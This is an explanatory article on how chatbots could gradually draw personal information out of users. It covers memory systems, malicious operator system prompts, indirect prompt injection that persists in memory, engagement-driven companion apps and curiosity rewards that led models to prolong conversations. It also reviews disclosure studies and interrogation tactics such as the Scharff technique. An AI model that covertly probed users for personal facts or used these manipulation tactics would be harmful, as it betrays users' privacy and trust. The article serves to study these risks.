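# How chatbots draw out personal information over long relationships

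## What is gradual elicitation, and who might do it?

Elicitation means getting information from someone through conversation without making the purpose plain. Gradual elicitation does this over many conversations, seeking only a little information in each. People have long done this to one another, but a single chatbot service can do it to millions of users and keep notes on all of them.

Suppose a woman uses the same chatbot for a month. In the first week she asks about buses and mentions that she lives in Lancaster. In the second she wants help with an email to her manager, and names the hospital where she works. In the third she asks whether she can drink alcohol with her medicine for Crohn's disease. In the fourth she asks for ideas for a birthday present for her partner, Marek. Each remark helped with the question she had that day. Together, they probably fit only one person, and they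 reveal that she has Crohn's disease.

### Facts offered, facts requested, facts inferred

This woman may have volunteered all four facts, in which case nobody elicited them. If the chatbot had answered the question about the email by asking which hospital she worked for, it would have requested that fact. If she had named only the medicine, the chatbot could have inferred the illness from that.

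*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions for an engineering purpose. It studies web agents, programs that book travel or shop on a user's behalf, and separates facts the user stated but the system failed to store, facts the system can infer from the dialogue, and facts it can get only by asking. For an engineer, these call for better note-taking, better inference and better questions, respectively. For anyone worried about privacy, the important difference is that requests appear in the transcript, where someone can count them, while an inference may leave the user nothing to see. An inference also need not start from words. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) describes research on how a picture of the user can emerge from metadata, the record of how someone uses a service.

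It isn't always clear whether a user volunteered information or was asked for it. A chatbot can respond to a disclosure with sympathy or a story of its own, and so invite more without asking a question. Psychologists call this reciprocity. Many questions, meanwhile, are innocent, such as asking which town someone is in when they want bus times. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, found that many of the models' questions serve to clarify a request or keep the user engaged, and that questions driven by something like curiosity are rare. Here, "probing" therefore means only a chatbot's requests for personal facts beyond what the user's purpose needs, and "drift" means a sustained rise in probing from one conversation to the next.

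Elicitation isn't always sinister. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) propose "information elicitation agents", which question people to serve an institution's goals instead of the user's. They train models to do this on 2,281 human dialogues, including oral histories, court proceedings and journalists' interviews. They use "elicitation" in a wider sense, which covers cases where people know whom the questions serve, as a witness in court does. Elicitation becomes a problem when a person believes that a conversation serves only her own ends, but it also serves someone else's.

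The worry that people will confide in a machine dates from the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program looked for a keyword and fitted the rest of the sentence into a template. For example, it turned "I am" followed by any phrase into "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. It kept no profile of its users. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum named keeping the conversation going as one of the script's main aims. He also told of his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, but typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, at first speculated that the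 women in his stories were composites, but later reported that they were fairly sure of the secretary's name. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, other users confessed problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked.

### What lasts between conversations

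Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. For each reply, the service sends the model the conversation so far, because the model does not remember earlier turns in the ordinary sense. The service also places a system prompt before the user's first message. This prompt contains the operator's instructions for how the chatbot should behave, and the user normally does not see it.

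A session is one continuous conversation. When it ends, the model no longer receives its text, so the next session starts from nothing unless the service has a memory, which stores facts from earlier sessions and gives them back to the model in later ones. The simplest kind of memory keeps everything. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used this kind in its experiments, adding a cleaned transcript of each session to a growing block of text that the model read in the next. Other systems are more selective. Wang and colleagues list designs that extract single facts and retrieve the relevant ones, stores that allow for forgetting, and graphs that track facts over time.

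To draw out personal information gradually, a chatbot needs a stored record of what the user has disclosed and which details are still missing. Without one, it will ask for the same small detail every week. The record need not be in a memory feature that the user can open and inspect. An operator who keeps the transcripts can assemble a profile from them long after the conversations, and can change the system prompt so that the chatbot asks for the missing details.

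Memory also changes which questions are worth asking. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15, which covers both the user's effort and the risk of disclosure, and knowing the answer improves each later task by 0.05. Asking produces a net loss of 0.10 on any single task, so an agent that considers only the current task never asks. Over four tasks, the answer is worth 0.20, which exceeds the penalty. In general, with a penalty *C* and an equal gain *g* at each use, asking is worthwhile once the expected number of uses exceeds *C*/*g*, which is three here. In their simulated tests, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were within budget and worth learning over 20 tasks were not worth asking about for one task alone. An agent that valued questions by the current task obtained 5.1% of them, and one that looked ahead obtained 80.3%.

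Wang and colleagues designed this calculation to benefit the user, and their agent does not return to a question the user has refused. But an advertiser or a fraudster could substitute their own gain for the user's and leave out the disclosure risk, which falls on the user anyway. Many more questions would then be worth asking. About the only risk left to them would be alarming the user, which is presumably a reason to ask for little at a time.

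Ordinary assistants mostly don't behave like this already, according to tests by Wu and colleagues. They gave eight leading models of early 2026 everyday tasks with a simulated user who had lasting preferences but never mentioned them. Even when the instructions explained that the model could ask about such preferences, six of the eight asked at most 0.14 relevant questions per session, or about one every seven sessions. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions concerned a preference the simulated user actually held. The preferences were about travel, shopping and schedules rather than secrets, and newer models may well ask more. Still, the results provide a rough baseline. If an assistant keeps asking about matters unrelated to the task, the cause is more likely to be an instruction or a training choice than the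 usual behavior of these models.

Wu and colleagues treat the reluctance as a defect, but they acknowledge that a system optimised to ask questions could "over-elicit personal information" and ask intrusive ones.

### Four routes

**An operator builds the chatbot to extract personal information.** *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who leaves the underlying model unchanged and only writes a system prompt telling it to work personal questions into the conversation. This takes little technical skill, and several platforms let outsiders publish custom chatbots made this way. OpenAI's store alone held more than three million custom chatbots. In the paper's trial, run from King's College London with 502 participants, chatbots instructed to extract personal information obtained significantly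 more of it than an ordinary one. The operator can sell the data, use it for fraud or use it to watch someone. The user sees the questions but not the system prompt, so they can't tell whether a friendly question is meant to help them or to collect their data.

**An attacker alters a chatbot that people already trust.** The attacker is neither the operator nor the user. One method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. If the chatbot then writes the planted instruction into its memory, the instruction can remain after the session ends. The attacker benefits, while the honest operator and the user are both victims. The user's answers normally go to the operator's servers, so the attacker also has to find a way to get them out. The user still sees the same app, name and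 company, so the trust she built up over months of honest service now helps the attacker.

**A company's revenue or product design rewards disclosure.** This can happen without anyone setting out to extract personal information. A companion app offers a persistent artificial character for friendship, romance or support. If its maker earns money from subscriptions, and users who have confided in the character stay subscribed, then each design change that prompts more confiding will look like a success. Advertising gives the company a more direct motive. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) counted 489 such apps in the two main app stores for *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. Their threat model includes apps that harm users intentionally, for instance through manipulative design meant to increase engagement, and apps that harm them unintentionally, through weak privacy protection.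 The company gains from disclosure, and up to a point so does the user, who gets a companion that knows her. She can read the privacy policy and look at the screens, but she cannot see which measurements the company used to choose between designs. Without those, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the company meant the app to draw out personal information or the product gradually developed that way.

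**A training objective rewards learning about the user.** Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning, a process that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, a team from Google and two universities, added points for finding out what kind of person the model was talking to. Their main test used a model as teacher and a simulated student who preferred one of two learning styles. After each turn a separate model read the conversation and estimated the probability, *p*, of the student's true style. The teacher's bonus was the rise in that estimate:

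bonus at turn *t* + 1 = *p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ

If a question about how the student likes to learn raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher gets a bonus of 0.4. The teacher learned to ask such questions in its first turn. In comparisons scored by another model, it beat a conventionally trained teacher about 75% of the time on personalisation, but only about 40% of the time on the general quality of the conversation. A teacher trained with a logarithmic version of the bonus won on both.

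A small change in the reward formula led the models to prolong their conversations, though no one had asked for that. Under the rule above, the bonuses add up to the final value of *p* minus its starting value, however long the conversation lasts, so the teacher gains nothing by prolonging it. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher at every turn for how far *p* was above chance, so a teacher that had reached 0.9 received another 0.4 with each further turn. The experiment shows that training can produce a tendency to ask questions even when no one means harm. It cannot show what such a reward would do over months with real people, because it covered only single conversations with simulated students, and a learning style is hardly sensitive information. Wan and colleagues left privacy to future work.

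In this case, the elicitation is meant to benefit the user, who gets better-fitted help, but it also benefits whoever holds the transcripts. The user can see less than in any of the other cases, because the tendency lies in the model itself and there is no incriminating system prompt to leak. A business that rents the model to build its own chatbot may not know about the tendency either.

### The same fact in the right and the wrong place

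A chatbot can learn sensitive information about someone without doing wrong. The woman in Lancaster had to name her medicine to get a good answer about it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for such cases better than a list of secret facts would. It holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Judging a flow means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on.

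The woman tells her doctor about her Crohn's disease, and the doctor writes to a specialist. This is proper, even if she never signed anything about the letter, because patients expect doctors to consult one another about treatment. It would be improper for someone at the surgery to pass the same information to her manager at the hospital, even if the manager were kind about it, because she gave it for her care and it would have reached someone with power over her job.

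With a chatbot the norms are less settled. She asked about alcohol and her medicine as she might ask a pharmacist, and talked about Marek as she might to a friend, but both remarks went to one company and perhaps into one memory. If the chatbot recalls the illness a week later when she asks for a recipe, she may well be glad. If it brings up the illness while she is shopping for Marek's present, and asks how he is coping with it, it has used the fact in a setting where she did not share it, and the question prompts her for another. Contextual integrity at least gives her grounds to object to that exchange, whereas a theory that covered only leaks to outsiders would not, because nothing has yet left the service.

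## Do people tell a chatbot more as the relationship lengthens?

The woman in Lancaster told her chatbot where she lived in the first week and what illness she had in the third. People often get to know each other in roughly that order, which psychologists have had a theory about since the 1970s. If the theory also holds for chatbots, an operator who wants personal information may need to do little more than keep users coming back.

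### What the theory predicts

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor argued in their 1973 social penetration theory that relationships grow closer mainly through self-disclosure, which means sharing personal information about oneself. They distinguished its breadth, the range of subjects a person will talk about, from its depth, how intimate the talk becomes on any one of them. Two colleagues who chat about football, holidays and the canteen have breadth with little depth, while someone who tells a stranger on a train all about her divorce, and nothing else, has depth with little breadth.

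Personal information is usually pictured as the layers of an onion. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), a study of conversations with a chatbot, used three of these layers to score how intimate each disclosure was. The outer layer holds biographical facts such as age, the middle one holds attitudes and opinions, and the core holds fears, needs and sources of shame. According to Altman and Taylor, people start at the outside and move inwards for as long as the benefits of disclosing, such as sympathy, seem to outweigh the drawbacks, such as embarrassment. They expected people to move inwards quickly at first and then slow down. If a relationship sours, people may also stop discussing subjects they once talked about.

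The theory predicts that chatbot users will cover more subjects over the first weeks and discuss them in more depth, provided the chatbot offers something in return. It is less clear how fast this should happen. Confiding in a chatbot seems to carry little risk, because it seems unlikely to gossip or think less of anyone, but its sympathy may also mean less to users than a friend's.

The intimacy of a disclosure is a poor guide to how much it would interest someone collecting data. A name, an employer and a home town are not very intimate, but they identify a person. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) separates "descriptive" intimacy, meaning personal details, from "evaluative" intimacy, meaning thoughts, opinions and feelings. A user who describes her feelings for months could still be harder to identify than one who names her employer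 in the first five minutes. Researchers who follow chatbot users over time often measure neither kind directly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that questioned people twice, used three items about how comfortable they were sharing thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, which doesn't show how much they shared.

### Why people confide in a machine at all

One explanation is that people talk more freely when they think nobody is judging them. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It’s Only a Computer* with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who conducted a spoken health interview. She nodded and expressed sympathy as she moved from easy questions, such as where the person came from, to questions about symptoms. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told others that a colleague in the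 next room was watching, listening and choosing her lines. They separately varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were talking to a computer were talking to a human operator, and some who thought a human was in control were talking to a computer.

The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist and analysed 154, with 77 in each belief group. Those who believed a computer was in control scored 16.54 on a scale of fear of being judged, against 18.61 for those who believed a human operator was. They also tried less to make a good impression, scoring 56.29 against 59.76. Whether a computer or an operator was actually in control made no difference to either score. The effects were fairly small. For fear of being judged, the paper reports an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, but the test result beside it implies about 0.4. The researchers also excluded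 people who hadn't believed what they were told, so the two groups were no longer fully random.

These scores measure how people felt, and someone who feels unafraid may still reveal little. Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reports that observers also rated the participants who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose. One of these participants told the researchers that "a human being would be judgmental".

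Gratch and colleagues connect their result to an older review by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclose more on computer forms than through traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Weisband and Kiesler suggested that answers seem to "disappear" into the computer. A modern chatbot service with a memory stores what people tell it, so people may be candid partly because they misunderstand where their words go.

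Other experiments suggest the opposite. People disclosed more personal information to a chatbot when researchers led them to believe it was human, according to a study described by Dolan (2025) in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies in which 492 people worked through questions designed to make strangers feel close. In the more emotional conversations, a language model created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. It apparently did so because it disclosed more about itself.

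These results may be compatible. People who believe a machine is listening fear judgment less, but they probably also feel less cared for. The first effect should matter more in an interview about symptoms and the second in a conversation meant to bring people together, and companion apps invite both kinds of talk.

A machine's advantage over a human listener may also change with time. Gratch and colleagues mention work by Vardoulakis in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human increasingly slanted their answers to look good, while patients who used a text-based system did so less and less. If that is right, people may gradually come to feel the same social pressure with a machine that has a face as they do with another person.

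### Seven chats with Mitsuku

The best-known negative result comes from Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis. They asked 118 people to get acquainted with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot later renamed Kuki. Most of the participants were students, according to Tilburg University, where both researchers worked. Each person had seven conversations of at least five minutes over three weeks and filled in a questionnaire after each one. According to a summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), liking for the chatbot and self-reported disclosure fell significantly over the three weeks, and at the end the participants did not see Mitsuku as a friend.

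The transcripts of the same experiment, however, show no significant change in how much people disclosed. For *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, coders went through all 420 conversations of 60 randomly chosen participants and marked every remark that revealed something personal. On average, these remarks made up about a quarter of what people said. Neither that share nor the intimacy of the disclosures changed significantly between the first conversation and the seventh.

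The participants reported disclosing less, but the coders did not detect a decline. Perhaps people who had stopped enjoying the conversations remembered them as less personal than they were. Or the coding may have missed a real decline. It covered only half the participants, and it measured disclosure as a share of all remarks, so someone who wrote and disclosed half as much in the last conversation as in the first would have the same share in both. Neither measure shows the increase that social penetration theory predicts.

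Mitsuku was a poor test of the theory, though. It worked largely from scripts, often gave replies that made no sense, and couldn't refer back to earlier conversations. Its personal statements also fell from 28% of its remarks in the first conversation to 20% in the last. If people disclose more only when they get something in return, they had little reason to disclose more to Mitsuku.

Even chatbots that talk about themselves have usually disclosed the same amount throughout a study. *Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (2025) criticizes most earlier studies for this, including one by Lee and colleagues from 2020. People normally adjust how much they disclose in response to what the other person last disclosed, and studies with a fixed level of chatbot disclosure don't test that part of the theory.

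The Mitsuku transcripts suggest that the chatbot's questions could matter more than the passage of time. When the chatbot's share of questions was ten percentage points higher, the participant's share of disclosures was about five points higher, and more intimate questions went with more intimate disclosures. This is a correlation, and a forthcoming person may well give a chatbot more to ask about. But it suggests that even a clumsy chatbot with no memory could affect how much people told it by asking more or fewer questions.

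### Twelve weeks with Replika

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg studied people who had chosen a companion chatbot for themselves. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) followed 28 users of Replika, a popular companion app, for 12 weeks, with questionnaires every two weeks and interviews every four. The researchers analysed the users' own accounts of their conversations for themes, so the study has no slope or average to compare with the Mitsuku results.

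These users talked to Replika about many things, from emotional troubles to everyday activities. But the range of topics could shrink as the relationship matured, which is nearly the opposite of the simple prediction. The researchers found at least four ways depth could develop, depending on the rewards and drawbacks users perceived. Some users found even talk about daily routines or a game of make-believe intimate.

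It makes sense that people would discuss a narrower range of topics once they settle into a routine. Someone who tried twenty subjects in her first two weeks may find that she mostly wants to talk about her mother. Her transcripts would then contain fewer new kinds of facts each week, but much more about her mother.

The Replika and Mitsuku results may differ for several reasons, which the two studies can't separate. Replika's users had sought it out, while Mitsuku's talked to it at scheduled times. The Replika study also lasted four times as long. Finally, Skjuve and colleagues asked people what disclosure meant to them, whereas the Mitsuku questionnaires measured how much people had disclosed.

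### What happens when the chatbot remembers

Newer systems can continue from the last conversation. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice agent called InteLLA once a day for ten sessions of about five minutes. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. It searched its notes on earlier conversations at every turn and opened each new session with a remark about something the student had told it before.

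After each session, the students rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they were talking to InteLLA about a wide range of topics and about personal matters. The average of the two rose by 0.081 points per session, or roughly 0.7 points between the first session and the tenth. It was the only one of five ratings to rise reliably. The students' enjoyment rose too little to rule out chance, and they did not come to feel more familiar with InteLLA.

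Feeling remembered seems to have been part of the reason. When a student rated the agent's memory and understanding one point higher in one session, her comfort with disclosing tended to be about 0.17 points higher in the next, after allowing for how comfortable she already was. Sumida and colleagues tested 20 such links between the students' ratings, so a few could have appeared by chance, but this one would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Enjoying one session also predicted more comfort in the next, but that link would not remain significant after the same correction.

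The experiment doesn't show that memory makes people open up, because it had no group with a forgetful agent. The students' ratings of the agent's memory also didn't improve over the ten sessions, even though its notes grew every day. Students who had enjoyed the previous session rated its memory higher in the next, so to some extent people feel remembered by an agent they already like. The effect of forgetting is easier to see in one interview, with a student whose agent forgot her cat's name and repeated its questions. She said she then gave up on building a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice.

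Comfort with disclosing also rose and fell between sessions in ways the average doesn't show. Sumida and colleagues examined 202 session-to-session changes and counted as sharp any that were more than one standard deviation from the typical change. Comfort rose sharply 32 times and dropped sharply 18 times, and it recovered after 13 of the drops. A user's comfort on a given day therefore did not depend only on how long she had known the agent.

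*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people actually disclosed, although to a robot and not a chatbot. The participants were informal caregivers, people who look after a relative or friend without pay. They talked online with a humanoid robot called Pepper about everyday topics ten times over five weeks, and disclosed more and more to it during that time. The same team had already found an increase in an earlier experiment of the same design, with 39 participants who were not selected as caregivers.

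Caregivers are often lonely, so they may have had more they wanted to talk about than most people. Still, two groups showed the same trend in their behaviour. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their robot gave little feedback, so a better conversation partner can't fully explain the trend. Having a regular occasion to talk about one's life may be part of the reason. In separate research, the same researchers had found that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, so a rising trend doesn't mean that machines draw out more than people do.

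Some of the largest trials of chatbot companionship have studied wellbeing rather than disclosure. Brigham and colleagues describe a randomised study of 981 people who talked with a GPT-4 model. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the AI, but this does not show that they confided more, because someone can spend hours on a chatbot writing stories or doing homework.

### Romantic relationships

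The strongest claims that people disclose more over time come from those who consider themselves in love with a chatbot. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 people who were or had been in a romance with an AI partner. Some relationships had lasted one to three months and others more than a year. All 17 said that their privacy boundaries had loosened as they grew closer to the AI. One said that if she had to choose between privacy and her partner, she would "choose her over privacy every single day".

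These disclosures included facts that a questionnaire about comfort misses. Thirteen of the 17 people had revealed personal details as the relationship developed, including their medical conditions, finances, sexual experiences, traumatic memories, jobs and where they lived. The other four remained more reserved.

Closeness seems to have mattered more than time. One man with several AI partners talked about his real life only to the one he was most attracted to. With the others, he usually played a character. Many participants used role-play as protection in this way, though several admitted that parts of their real selves slipped through as trust grew.

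The AI partners also influenced what people disclosed. One participant began by asking his partner about herself and her mind, then told her his first name, his age and perhaps his country. A woman who hesitated to send a photograph told her partner she was worried about privacy, and sent one after it said it wouldn't store the picture. The partner couldn't guarantee this, because the company running the service controls the servers. The influence could also reduce disclosure, as when another participant stopped sending pictures of his face after his AI partner objected.

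There are good reasons to be careful with the unanimous result. Ma and colleagues interviewed each person once, looking back, and people tend to describe a romance as growing more open over time. They also asked, "As the relationship deepened, what kinds of information did you start sharing?", which takes for granted that it deepened and that people shared more. To help participants tell the early stage from the intimate one, the researchers suggested signs to look for, including how sensitive the shared information was. If people date the start of intimacy partly by when they began sharing sensitive things, they are almost bound to report that the two went together. The interviews are good evidence of what some users eventually reveal, but much weaker evidence of how disclosure changes from month to month.

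### Novelty, drop-out and self-selection

Croes and Antheunis blamed the decline in their experiment partly on the novelty wearing off. Mitsuku became predictable after the first conversation, and talking to it was less fun. A modern language model is much less likely to become predictable within five minutes, so the same decline might come later or not at all.

Novelty can also produce a rise. A student who has never talked about her life to a machine, in front of a webcam, will probably feel awkward on the first day and less so on the fourth. Her comfort would rise and then level off. A straight line fitted to her ratings over ten sessions would slope upwards, as it would if she were going to keep opening up for years. The result from Sumida and colleagues is consistent with both patterns, and Altman and Taylor's theory supports the first, since it describes a quick start and slower later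 stages. It would be a mistake to extend 0.081 points per session to the hundredth session, especially since the scale stops at 7.

Drop-out is more misleading, because it can make average disclosure rise when nobody has changed. Suppose 100 people start using an app. Half are reserved and reveal two personal facts a week, and half are open and reveal six, so the average is four. By the third month, 40 of the reserved users and five of the open ones have left. The average is now (10 × 2 + 45 × 6) / 55, or about 5.3. The company would see average disclosure rise by about a third, although each remaining user reveals as much as before.

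Drop-out doesn't affect all the studies equally. Sumida and colleagues compared each student with herself, had 94.6% of the ratings they wanted, and traced the missing ones to recording failures and bad connections, so drop-out can't explain their result. It is a bigger problem for the Replika study, whose "new" users could already have had the app for up to eight weeks when the study began, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Anyone who had deleted Replika after three days was unlikely to take part.

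Self-selection is even stronger among the romantic users. The researchers found them largely through online communities devoted to AI partners, and only people who had formed a relationship with an AI were eligible, which excluded those who tried a companion and felt nothing. This is a serious flaw for a claim about the average person. It matters less for judging who is at risk from gradual elicitation, because an operator could question people over months only if they kept using the chatbot that long.

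People therefore don't always disclose more to a chatbot as time passes. Some do become more open over weeks, especially if they like the chatbot and feel that it remembers them. The best-measured increase, among the students who talked to InteLLA, was modest. Others lose interest or settle into a few familiar subjects. None of these researchers assigned some people to a long relationship and others to a short one, so it is unclear how much of any increase is due to time itself and how much to liking the chatbot or being the sort of person who keeps using it.

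But an operator can build a detailed record even if users never become more open. The participants who had grown bored with Mitsuku were still making personal statements in about a quarter of their remarks at the end. At 40 remarks a conversation, that would be ten disclosures each time and 70 after seven conversations. Some would be repeats and many would be trivial, but a service that kept them all would still have more information about each person after every conversation.

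## Does asking gradually work better than asking outright?

The fear of gradual elicitation rests on the assumption that someone who would refuse a blunt question will reveal the same fact if the questions come slowly and from a friend. Otherwise, an operator who wants to know whether the woman in Lancaster has a chronic illness could have the chatbot ask her on the first day, instead of waiting three weeks and risking that she deletes the app before the subject comes up. Much of the evidence for this assumption comes from espionage, police work and marketing rather than from chatbots.

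### What intelligence services warn about

The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* is a brochure for potential targets of elicitation. A longer version, which a blogger preserved as *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (2015), describes elicitation conversations as usually "non-threatening, easy to disguise, deniable, and effective". They can happen in person, by phone or in writing.

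Deniability is probably the most useful concept for thinking about how chatbots elicit personal information. Each question in a good elicitation has an innocent reading, so if the target objects, the elicitor can say he was only making conversation. The same explanation is always available when a companion app asks where its user works, and it will often be true.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) tells staff to report any suspicious conversation and let specialists assess it, because elicitation is hard to recognise. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025) lists flattery, subtle questioning, professional requests and appeals to a person's expertise as techniques academic researchers should look out for.

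Elicitation, as this guidance describes it, need not be slow. An elicitor might get everything he wants over one dinner at a conference. The agencies wrote the guidance as a warning and give no success rates. They presumably know most about the attempts that somebody noticed, which may not be typical.

### Appearing to know already

Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, used friendly conversation to get prisoners of war to reveal information without realising it (Luke, 2020, *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*). Researchers have since turned his approach into five tactics, and psychologists have tested the method at some length.

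The interviewer is friendly and doesn't press for information. He begins by telling the source what he already knows, at enough length that she concludes he knows nearly everything. When he wants a particular detail, he makes a claim for her to confirm or correct, rather than asking directly. If she says something new, he treats it as unimportant or already known.

Suppose a man wants to find out from a woman what day a delivery is. He talks about the people involved and the van they have hired, which he learned about elsewhere, and mentions in passing that the delivery is on Thursday. She says it's on Friday, and he goes back to talking about the van. She has corrected a small mistake and may never realise that the day was the only detail he didn't know.

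The method is designed for people who are willing to say something but want to control how much. Such a person tries to work out what the interviewer wants to learn and withholds it. She can immediately see what he doesn't know if he asks a direct question, but not if he mixes a claim in with accurate details. Confirming a claim also feels less like helping him than answering a question would.

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first scientific test of the Scharff technique, Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues gave 93 participants information about a planned terrorist attack. The participants then played an informant and were told to reveal neither too much nor too little. Most of the later experiments compare Scharff's tactics with a "direct approach", which mixes open and specific questions. In a phone version with 90 participants, interviewers using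 Scharff's tactics obtained more new information than those using the direct approach.

According to Oleszkiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence*, people questioned in Scharff's way found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted and consistently underestimated how much new information they had given. If chatbot users make the same mistake, their own estimates of how much they have disclosed will be least reliable where elicitation has worked best.

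The technique doesn't always draw out more new information than direct questioning. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, which tested it on small groups, the two methods produced the same amount. People questioned with the technique still underestimated how much they had revealed and overestimated how much the others in their group had revealed, while people questioned directly overestimated their own contribution. Luke's review of the whole set of experiments nevertheless supports the claims that the technique draws out more new information, makes the interviewer seem better informed, and leads sources to underestimate what they have said.

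*Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017) reports an experiment that comes close to testing elicitation over time. Interviewers met each source three times, using Scharff's tactics with half the sources and direct questions with the rest. Over the three interviews combined, the Scharff group gave significantly more new information. Its members again underestimated their contribution, though this time the difference was not statistically significant. Because both groups had three interviews, the experiment can't show whether three meetings draw out more information than a single long one.

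There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to chatbots. The participants were guarding facts about an invented plot learned for the experiment, whereas a chatbot user would be guarding facts about her own life. They also knew they were being interviewed. A user who thinks she is getting help with an email has no reason to hold back, so the tactics may meet less resistance.

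A chatbot with a memory has one advantage over a human interviewer, though. The interviewer has to prepare to give the impression of knowing a lot, while the chatbot really does have a file on its user and can mention details from it at any time. Wrong guesses can draw out as much as right ones. If the chatbot assumes that the woman in Lancaster is a nurse, she may well reply that she's a pharmacist. The chatbot may not intend this, since language models often make mistaken assumptions. Counting a chatbot's questions would miss some of its probing, because statements that invite correction can also draw out information.

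### From a small request to a larger one

People are more likely to agree to a large request if they have already agreed to a small one, which is known in marketing as the foot-in-the-door effect. *Tell me more, tell me more* (Fleming, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of researchers who want to enter a woman's home to check which household products she uses. She is more likely to let them in if she has first answered a few simple questions about household products. The average effect is small, but many experiments have found it, including some with days or weeks between the two requests. On one website, 4.9% of visitors who were first shown a petition donated money, compared with 1.6% of those who saw no petition.

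Psychologists disagree about why agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one. People may conclude from their first answer that they are helpful and then act accordingly, or they may want to be consistent with that answer. They may also get used to requests on that subject. The last explanation would be the most worrying for privacy, because it doesn't depend on the person feeling good about having helped.

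Fleming and colleagues tested the effect on personal data. They had 27 students answer up to 67 questions about themselves, on subjects from height to sexual fantasies. One to three days later, each student saw the questions listed from least to most intrusive and chose how far down the list to sell their answers. The researchers falsely said they would publish the sold answers on a website for two weeks. Each item sold raised the student's chance of winning £5. When the students made the same decision again later in the session, the average number of items sold rose from 38.7 to 43.0. Any extra items were more intrusive than the ones before, because they came further down the list.

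A second study asked 132 students what they would sell, without any real sale. The average rose from 25.3 items the first time they were asked to 27.8 the second, while their stated concern about privacy didn't fall. Most of the students, 104, gave the same answer both times. Ten said they would sell fewer items the second time, by an average of 10, and 18 said they would sell more, by an average of 24. The whole increase came from those 18, about one student in seven. If chatbot users are similar, repeated requests would have no effect on most of them and a large effect on a few.

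Neither study quite tests the foot-in-the-door effect, because the second request repeated the first instead of asking for more. Neither had a comparison group that considered the list only once, at the later point, and Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that repetition alone might help. Their findings are still relevant to a chatbot that returns to a question its user has declined, since some people evidently answer differently the second time without being given a better reason. But they made both requests in a single sitting, so the personal-data results can't show whether a week's pause would strengthen or weaken the effect.

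### Which questions should come first?

A chatbot that moves from bus times to medical history follows the order in which, according to social penetration theory, friends open up to each other. Youngme Moon tried something like this with a computer in 2000. According to *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026), the computer told users something about itself before each question. In one exchange, it said that it could run at speeds up to 266 MHz, but that most people never needed such speeds, so it rarely got used to its full potential. Then it asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

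People disclosed more to this computer than to one that only asked questions. They also found it more attractive and were more likely to buy something from it. Probably few of them believed that a machine minded having a fast processor, so the form of an exchange was apparently enough to produce these effects.

Moon's computer also made its disclosures and questions more intimate as the conversation went on, and Moon argued that easy questions warm people up for hard ones. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found the opposite when they varied the order of intrusive questions in a survey. People were most forthcoming when the questions became less intrusive, and less so when they became more intrusive, which is the order that someone patiently drawing out information would presumably choose.

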